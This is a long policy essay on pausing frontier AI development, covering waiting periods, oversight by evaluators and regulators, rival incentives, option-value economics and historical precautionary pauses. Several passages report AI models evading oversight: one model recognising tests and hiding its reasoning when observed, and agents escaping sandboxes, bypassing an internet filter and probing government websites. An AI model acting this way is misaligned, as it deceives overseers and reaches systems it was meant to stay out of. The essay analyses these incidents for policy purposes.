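The proposal gives the length of the wait in days, but it doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable.

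### How much time the waits would buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, instead considers how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold.

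He is more positive about the waiting periods. He estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

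Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a wait for each new model would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Research continues during each wait because the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. If all research stopped, 60-day waits over six generations of models would add up to 360 days.

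These estimates share a model and are very uncertain, so their agreement is weak evidence. The basic mechanism is still convincing. A wait achieves little unless the new model is much better at research than the old one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. A wait of 60 to 90 days probably wouldn't, but the law might still do so because an agency could lengthen the wait.

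Lifland thinks even two years would be too short, because nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume, slowly, only if that failed. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than set capability thresholds, which require somebody to judge whether safety has kept up.

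### Who decides that a model has crossed the threshold

The company that builds a model knows the most about it and usually loses the most by stopping. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the companies generally did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development.

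A company can drop even a clear pledge whenever it wants. Since February 2026, Anthropic's promise to pause has applied only if it has a significant lead. If the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, that condition may seldom hold. To its credit, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, but nobody could have required it to.

Companies may also go ahead when a test is inconclusive. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

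Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's pause. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The essay also mentions no check on which jobs use a new model during its first 14 days, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

The delay has some independent support. Anthropic said in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The company could remove most of the remaining doubt by giving outside evaluators its training schedule in advance and letting them inspect the computing logs.

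Embedded evaluators are the natural people to do this. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that under Amodei's plan, these evaluators could enter a company's offices, read its internal risk assessments and publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

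The visit also showed the arrangement's limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz writes that AI companies are not giving evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks without taking it seriously. An evaluator who finds a model dangerous can publish a warning but cannot stop the training run.

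A regulator can have the power to impose restrictions. In June 2026 Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, arguing that AI, like aircraft, is essential to the economy and can kill many people if companies design it badly. His November proposal goes beyond product approval by also letting the government block training and use inside the company.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, and it can ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk, its evaluation must raise a "serious and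 substantiated concern", a standard that requires more than conjecture but not proof. The Act doesn't expressly let the Commission stop a training run.

The regulator may be wrong. Brivael Le Pogam, an entrepreneur quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), calls the regulator a single point of failure and complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. This worry is more than theoretical because, with the Fable 5 order, a few officials removed a model from every customer without publishing a reason.

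Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. A sensible version would require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court. It would also separate the evaluators who report a danger from the officials who act on it, so that one captured or incompetent body could not control both steps. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls however good the process is, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies.

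Too many protections can make the power to halt an AI system useless. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had promoted to Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt. It would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington, and could have done so only over an *imminent* risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Hardly any speculative hazard would pass that test before the model existed. The November essay proposes much broader powers, but there is no bill text for it yet, so it is unclear which version Anthropic will lobby for.

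### Why rivals may undo a lone pause

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company now wants common standards, so that developers who take longer over safety don't lose out to those who hurry. By contrast, its 2025 safety framework had allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez points out.

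The break-even formula shows how much a rival's response matters. Suppose two developers each account for half the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and a pause costs a developer $10 billion and halves its share of the risk.

| What happens | Total cost | Risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pauses, and the other carries on as before | $10 billion | 25% | 4% |
| One pauses, and the other hurries, raising its own share of the risk by 40% | $10 billion | 5% | 20% |
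| Both pause | $20 billion | 50% | 4% |

Coordination helps in this example because it stops the second company from hurrying. If a lone pause left that company's behaviour unchanged, a joint pause would be no better value.

The companies must also guess what their rivals will do. Suppose one of them values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | −4 |
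| Carry on | 2 | 0 |

Suppose two rival AI companies would each most like a joint pause, but each finds pausing worth the risk only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will pause too. If neither trusts the other that much, neither will pause. Outside evaluators could solve this problem by confirming that both have paused.

If carrying on while the rival pauses were worth 5 instead of 2, each company would do better by carrying on, whether or not the other paused. Evaluators would then not be enough, and a pause would need enforcement. A penalty of more than 4 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice in both cases. This need for enforcement is the best argument for putting Amodei's waiting period into law, and it applies equally to Pachocki's idea of common limits on predictive loss.

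 Companies that negotiate such limits among themselves may break competition law, so Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

A company that pauses alone keeps some of the benefits even if its rivals continue. Pausing its own agents prevents them from breaking into somebody's computers. Any better protection for model weights that it adds during the pause also lasts after training resumes. A lone pause is weakest against misuse, because an attacker who can't get help from one company's model may get it from another's. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5 when it said that other public models could find the same flaws.

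People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether a company should stop developing AI on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander argues against it, as Mowshowitz summarises him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, because if careful companies and employees stop and no global pause follows, less careful people will build the technology. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign in protest raise awareness. Alexander's argument is stronger if the careful company would make the final system safer, but its executives are poorly placed to judge that.

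An American law could coordinate American companies, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A 60-day wait might fit within that lead, but repeated waits would use it up. The wait of many years that Lifland wants would almost certainly require an agreement with China and a way for each country to check that the other was keeping it.

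## How long a restriction should last and what should lift it

Each month of a pause delays a technology's benefits and may use up a developer's lead. But the pause may also let people find out whether the hazard is real or build better protection against it. If they do neither, the pause mostly postpones the danger. How long a restriction should last therefore depends mainly on how fast people learn while it is in force.

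### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can dam a valley. If the valley is ordinary, the dam is worth $100 million. If it contains a plant that grows nowhere else, flooding it does $80 million more harm than good. The two cases are equally likely, so building now is worth $10 million on average. A botanical survey would settle the question in a year, and a year's delay costs $5 million. Waiting for the survey is worth $45 million on average, because the government then builds only if the plant isn't there.

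Waiting a year without a survey would be worth only $5 million. The difference of $40 million is the *quasi-option value*, or option value for short: the value of information that the government can still act on because it hasn't yet done something irreversible. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

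The OECD gives three conditions for option value: uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. If the government could remove the dam and get the plant back, it could build at once. If nobody were doing a survey, waiting would cost $5 million and gain nothing.

A developer can't undo the publication of an AI model's weights. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, and a company that loses its lead during a pause may never get it back. Option value therefore counts both for and against a restriction.

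The same reasoning shows when to stop waiting. Suppose a finished model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would do $1 billion of net harm. Each month of testing has a 30% chance of revealing the danger if it exists, and each month of delay costs $5 million. As the tests keep finding nothing, another month of them is worth less:

| Months of testing so far, with nothing found | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected saving from another month |
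|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | $15.0 million |
| 1 | 3.6% | $10.7 million |
| 2 | 2.5% | $7.5 million |
| 3 | 1.8% | $5.3 million |
| 4 | 1.2% | $3.7 million |

The company should test for four months and then release the model, even though a 1.2% chance of danger remains. If the tests had only a 5% chance per month of finding the danger, the first month would save $2.5 million and cost $5 million, so pausing to test would not be worth it. The company would then have to choose between releasing the model at once and never releasing it.

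### When people learn only by using the technology

The botanists in the dam example would learn the same thing whether or not anyone planned to build. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. Some harms come to light only when people use a technology, so people learn nothing about those harms by waiting. Two economic analyses of AI reach very different conclusions largely because they differ on whether people can learn about its harms without using it.

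*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, however few of them use the technology. In its worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it arrives, half the industries then using the technology cannot give it up. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to 8.4%, and after 40 years to 3.3%.

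The best policy in this example is to start with the industries where the technology could do the least damage, and to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its abilities. Its benefits also come so far in the future that a short delay loses little of their value. This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. Acemoglu and Lensman find the opposite for industries where the damage would be small.

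Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people learn by using AI. There are two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of people who use the technology. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. With nothing to learn, society should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 1/4. If use reveals the harm and society can then withdraw the technology, the limit rises:

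highest acceptable chance of harm = (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*) = 1.9 / 4.9 = 39%

Here *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *δ* the weight on the second period. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, but the second brings an expected gain of 0.63, because society continues only if the technology is safe. The table shows how much of the technology society should adopt in the first period:

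| Chance of harm | Nothing to learn | Use reveals the harm, and society can withdraw | Use reveals the harm, but society can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 26% | None | All | 47% |
| 35% | None | All | None |

(These figures follow from the expected payoffs in a 2024 manuscript of Gans's article. Some of the formulas printed there do not match those payoffs.)

When society can't withdraw the technology, learning from use makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists less so. An optimist chooses 69% adoption instead of full adoption, and someone who would otherwise refuse the technology chooses 47%. If laboratory tests could reveal the harm without any use, caution would be the better choice more often. If tests had a 50% chance of revealing it, even the optimist facing a 20% chance of irreversible harm should adopt nothing in the first period.

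Both kinds of learning apply to AI. A laboratory trial can measure whether an unreleased model helps novices grow a virus. Gans argues that laboratory trials are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless until millions of people change their habits. A total ban on such a product might never be lifted on the evidence, because collecting that evidence requires at least a limited trial with users.

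In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and trying it in a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it. They find that a tax on harm does not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

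### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning by waiting and learning from use at the same time. Its solution is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. For example, a regulator might cap a technology at 1,000 users in January and raise the cap to 10,000 in April unless the first users report serious faults. The company may always scale up more slowly.

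They prove that this policy gives the best guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. The argument has two parts:

1. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself. The speed limit follows that path.
2. If the company knows more, it may decide to go more slowly. It cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success, so anything that worries the company enough to slow it down should worry society too. Going slower therefore does society no harm on average.

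A tax on scaling up gives a weaker guarantee than a hard cap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that a tax on research does badly when a company is slightly too optimistic, because the company keeps paying the tax and carries on, whereas a hard cap stops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the speed limit later, which matters if companies expect officials to give in.

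The proof assumes that nobody can reverse a scale-up, and that whatever harms society also harms the company, though perhaps less. The theorem doesn't cover a company that profits from a product that damages everyone else, and such a company would have no reason to slow down on its own. The regulator must also know enough to work out its own best path, which is the hardest part in practice. Still, with a cap that rises in steps, the regulator doesn't have to choose one date on which everything resumes.

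### A ceiling, a deadline and an unknown

Waiting is also useful if researchers spend the time making the technology safer. Gan models a regulator who promises both to limit the danger and to limit the delay. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard is:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

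Safety knowledge accumulates, and each addition of 0.69 halves every later hazard. The main scenario runs from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually everything:

1. **The ceiling.** The hazard may never exceed 0.0492 a month, which means a 4.8% chance of catastrophe per month from three companies together.
2. **The deadline.** No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so there are 30 months available.
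3. **The gap.** Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Closing that gap takes about 5.8 halvings.
4. **The research needed.** If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.
5. **The test.** Since 17.2 is less than 30, the two promises may be compatible. But if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed, no rule can keep both.

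The 57% limit is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building models. Gan's practical plan devotes the first year entirely to safety research and then carries out the development that would have happened at full speed. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so that development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of services. The loss is this small because most of the value comes late in the five years, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. A company with no customers for that long would struggle to pay for the computing power in the model, which doubles every six months.

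Gan acknowledges that all these results rest on judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% risk, the 18 months and the rival's lag. Gan estimated how productive safety research is from the project's guess that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the risk to about 40%. If the risk at full speed were 25% and nothing else changed, the final model's hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling, and the minimum research time would fall from 17.2 months to 10.5.

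The model is more useful for showing how the effect of a restriction depends on whether safety research works. If safety research produces nothing, a permanent limit on capability research *raises* the risk in the scenario by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. If it works as assumed, a 12-month pause at the start that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The regulator has to choose a policy before knowing which case is closer to the truth, so measuring whether safety research works may be worth more than extending a pause by a few months.

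### What delay costs people alive today

For people who are old or ill, a long pause may last the rest of their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even at a 97% risk of catastrophe, though he says this doesn't make a risk that high acceptable.

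A simplified calculation shows when delay costs these people more than it saves. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a successful superintelligence would give all survivors very long lives, and that launching it now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. An existing person's chance of a very long life is then 80%. After a year's delay, only 99.25% of today's people are alive to benefit, so the delay helps them on average only if:

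99.25% × (80% + reduction in risk) > 80%

The delay must therefore reduce the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Existing people should want to wait if safety research cuts the risk by two points a year, but go ahead if it cuts the risk by only a tenth of a point.

The case for speed therefore depends on both slow progress in safety and the prospect of very long lives. In Gan's scenario, a year-long early pause cuts the risk by 60 percentage points, so even someone who cared only about people alive today would choose it. But as safety research continues, each further year of delay will probably reduce the risk by less, and at some point another year will lose more lives than it saves.

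For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In Gan's scenario, an early pause is better because knowledge gained early protects every later model. But if safety research is three times as productive by the end of the 18 months and half of the early knowledge has become useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to just after month nine. A late pause therefore makes sense if researchers need the advanced model to learn how to make it safe, but it has to start before that model is too dangerous to keep running.

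In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says in his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the view that aims to minimise existential risk, and that other factors matter for deciding what is best overall. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, since they lose little from a few years' wait but everything if humanity dies out. The reversal in Jones's figures for medical gains shows that counting them doesn't always favour delay, but it does when only the technology's arrival date is in question.

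### Four ways to end a restriction

People who impose a restriction can say in advance what will lift it. The four main options differ most in what happens if nobody learns anything:

| Release condition | What ends the restriction | If nobody learns anything | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The calendar | Work resumes | The danger may be as great as before |
| Safety milestone | A named test result or safeguard | The restriction stays | The milestone may be vague or out of reach |
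| Burden of proof on the developer | The developer shows that the risk is below a set level | The restriction stays | The developer may choose flattering tests |
| Sunset unless renewed | A date, unless an authority extends the restriction | Work resumes unless the authority acts | Renewal may become automatic, or politics may block it |

Ending a restriction on a fixed date limits the delay but not the risk, while ending it at a milestone limits the risk but not the delay. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the hazard ceiling uses 12 months of its lead if safety research works as assumed, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that can't accept a 52-month delay should say so at the start, because companies have little reason to meet a milestone that everyone expects the government to abandon.

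Placing the burden of proof on developers works only if they could meet the standard. For example, a developer could be required to show that outside experts fail to extract dangerous instructions in 500 hours. That is demanding but achievable, whereas requiring proof that the model is safe may keep the restriction in place forever.

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing it. This is a good default when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is reversible, because a restriction that nobody can still justify expires without having to be repealed. A restriction meant to prevent irreversible harm should usually stay in place until someone shows it is no longer needed, because if delay or deadlock let it lapse, any resulting harm couldn't be undone.

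Option value also limits when a restriction should be renewed. If six months of testing have produced no new information, the prospect of learning can justify another six only if someone has a better plan for the tests. Otherwise the choice is between accepting the risk and stopping permanently, and calling a permanent stop a pause hides that choice.

### What ended earlier pauses

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that could spread. They said they were judging a potential risk, not a demonstrated one. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop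 the organisms spreading.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended about seven months after it began, at a conference of around 150 people at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Scientists had learned little by then about whether the hazard was real, but they could still proceed by matching the strictness of the containment to the estimated danger. One idea was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The conference still ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

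Much of the evidence on the hazard came after the pause ended. In experiments published in 1979, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus almost never infected mice, and the NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. Ending the pause early helped because scientists could then do the experiments under containment, whereas waiting for proof of safety might have prevented them.

The American pause on *gain-of-function* research lasted much longer. On 17 October 2014, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through the air. Accidents in federal laboratories that summer had added to an existing debate about bird flu experiments. The pause had no set end date and would last until a public review led to a new policy, although officials let several projects resume sooner.

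The consultancy Gryphon Scientific compared the risks and benefits of the research and found little data on laboratory accidents and human error. An advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky projects before funding them.

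The review usefully narrowed the problem, but the milestone was a new procedure, not a finding about safety. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 an executive order again directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. This kind of milestone is achievable because officials can always finish writing a policy, but the policy may or may not reduce the danger.

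OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were shorter, and the company set its own conditions for ending them. It spent the two-week halt in August strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that and restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. By then OpenAI had learned mostly about its defences, because the Hugging Face investigation had shown how its agents got out.

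The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much broader pause covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Whichever incidents prompted the pause, the safeguards that allowed the August pause to end had not fully stopped agents from reaching systems they were supposed to stay out of.

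OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. It had classified GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so it had presumably resumed at least some testing. Outsiders can check little about a condition that depends on the company's confidence. OpenAI could instead have asked an outside team to make 10,000 independent attempts to reach the internet from inside the training environment. If none succeeded, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.03%, and the company could decide in advance whether that was low enough.

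## What acting on weak evidence has cost

Acting on weak evidence will sometimes mean restricting a harmless technology. Critics of precaution often say that such mistakes would be common. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

### How often precaution proves mistaken

Hansen and colleagues collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature on health and the environment and from interviews with experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found only four cases in which regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk wasn't there. To judge the evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and then on journal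 articles.

The list of cases that Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in 2013 adds up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
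| The precaution could have created another risk | 6 | Removing nitrites, which prevent botulism, from cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms were failed forecasts. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again, and in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. The other two concerned products. From 1977, saccharin had to carry a warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though the mechanism does not seem to operate in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, and they approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s.

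The swine flu programme shows how reasonable alarm can lead to a poor choice of remedy. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had caught a virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Congress approved $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 flu epidemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could prevent half of such a loss, then by the break-even formula it was worth buying as long as the probability of a similar epidemic was above about 7%.

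No epidemic came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, and officials feared that distributing the vaccine at that point would take too long. Stockpiling would have saved little of the money spent on production, but it would have spared healthy people the side effects.

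#### Why the count can't give a failure rate

We can't take 4 out of 88, or about 5%, as the share of precautions that prove mistaken, because the 88 are cases somebody had already complained about and the largest group is unsettled. Among the 64 cases in which the risk was real, unreal or in dispute, the share of false alarms is 6% if every disputed risk turns out to be real and 56% if none does. This range assumes that regulators acted in all 64 cases.

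Many of these disputes may never end, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Showing that a precaution was a mistake therefore takes strong evidence, even if the precaution was adopted on weak evidence.

When people prevent a hazard, they cannot prove afterwards that it was real. If all 200 million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine and no epidemic had followed, people would have credited the vaccine. We know the alarm was false because most Americans did not get it and the disease still appeared nowhere in the world that winter. If an AI company pauses training and no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one or achieved nothing.

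Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called many risks "real" on weak grounds, sometimes treating a statistical association as a proven cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. He argues that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which may be why Hansen and colleagues found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but maintain that genuine false alarms are rare.

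The count is also based only on whether the hazard existed, but a precaution against a real hazard can still do more harm than good. Hansen and Tickner, for example, reject the classification of nuclear power as a false alarm because major accidents happen, reactors produce radioactive waste, and nuclear electricity has a high price. The price is a reason not to build a reactor, but it isn't a hazard, and none of these points shows that closing a working reactor makes people safer.

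### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany promptly took eight of its 17 reactors offline and decided within months to close all 17 by 2022. The evidence that reactors can melt down was overwhelming, but little of it was new evidence about German reactors. At most, the accident was a reason to trust reassuring safety calculations less.

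In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used a machine learning model to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced with and without the reactor closures. They trained the model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and plant output. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

*The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) estimates that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. The total consists of $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity, $1.8 billion for carbon emissions and $8.7 billion for about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, with each death valued at $7.9 million. The estimated benefit from lower accident risk and less waste was under $200 million a year.

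The estimate later fell to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the published version (Jarvis et al., 2022), which uses data up to 2019, according to Deschenes (2022) in *Out of phase*. For avoided accidents alone to justify even €3 billion a year, the closed reactors would have had to cause a €500 billion accident about once every 170 years if they had stayed open.

Mark Delucchi, a Berkeley researcher quoted in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, complains that the economists answered an obvious question. He says everyone knew that coal did more harm than nuclear power, and the question that matters is how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Defenders of the phase-out also point to renewable energy, whose output had grown twice as fast by 2020 as nuclear output had fallen, according to the German energy think tank Agora Energiewende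 (2021).

The growth of renewables doesn't remove the cost, because the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) that fossil fuels would then have supplied 26.6% of German electricity in 2023 instead of 46.92%. A better objection is that part of the cost comes from a decision that predates Fukushima. An earlier German government had already planned to close every reactor by about 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had only recently extended their lives when the accident happened.

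Japan had stronger evidence of danger because the meltdowns had happened there, under its own regulators, and its other reactors were also on coasts exposed to earthquakes. All of these reactors had stopped by May 2012, although two restarted that summer.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that electricity prices rose when Japan replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, so people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The price increases varied by region, reaching as much as 38%, which let the researchers separate the effect of price from national trends. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the effect was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600.

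The working paper compares these deaths with those from the accident and finds that the price rise killed more people. But the shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, so the deaths should instead be weighed against the probability of another accident multiplied by its likely death toll. It is also hard to separate the effect of higher prices from that of the government's appeals to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, finds that those appeals raised deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. However, the price study leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, so the shutdown may have caused more deaths than the study suggests.

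### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, but for two decades no country allowed farmers to grow it commercially.

In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that this delay lost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. Using an option-value model like the one in the dam example, they calculated that the perceived costs of approval must have been at least $199 million a year over that decade to make waiting worthwhile.

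The evidence of danger was weak throughout. Opponents described possible mechanisms, such as modified genes spreading to other rice, but nobody had recorded any harm from eating the modified rice. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States reviewed it in 2017 and 2018 and raised no safety concerns. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless classify genetically modified organisms as a whole as unsettled science, so their four false alarms would not include a long delay of this kind.

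The 1.4 million figure depends on the rice having been ready for use. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover dispute this in *Disembedding Grain* (2017), arguing that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as the ones farmers already grew. The first version also contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one arrived only in 2005. If only half of the decade's delay was due to regulation, and the losses were spread evenly, regulation led to the loss of about 0.7 million years of life, which is still a great deal given how weak the case against the rice was.

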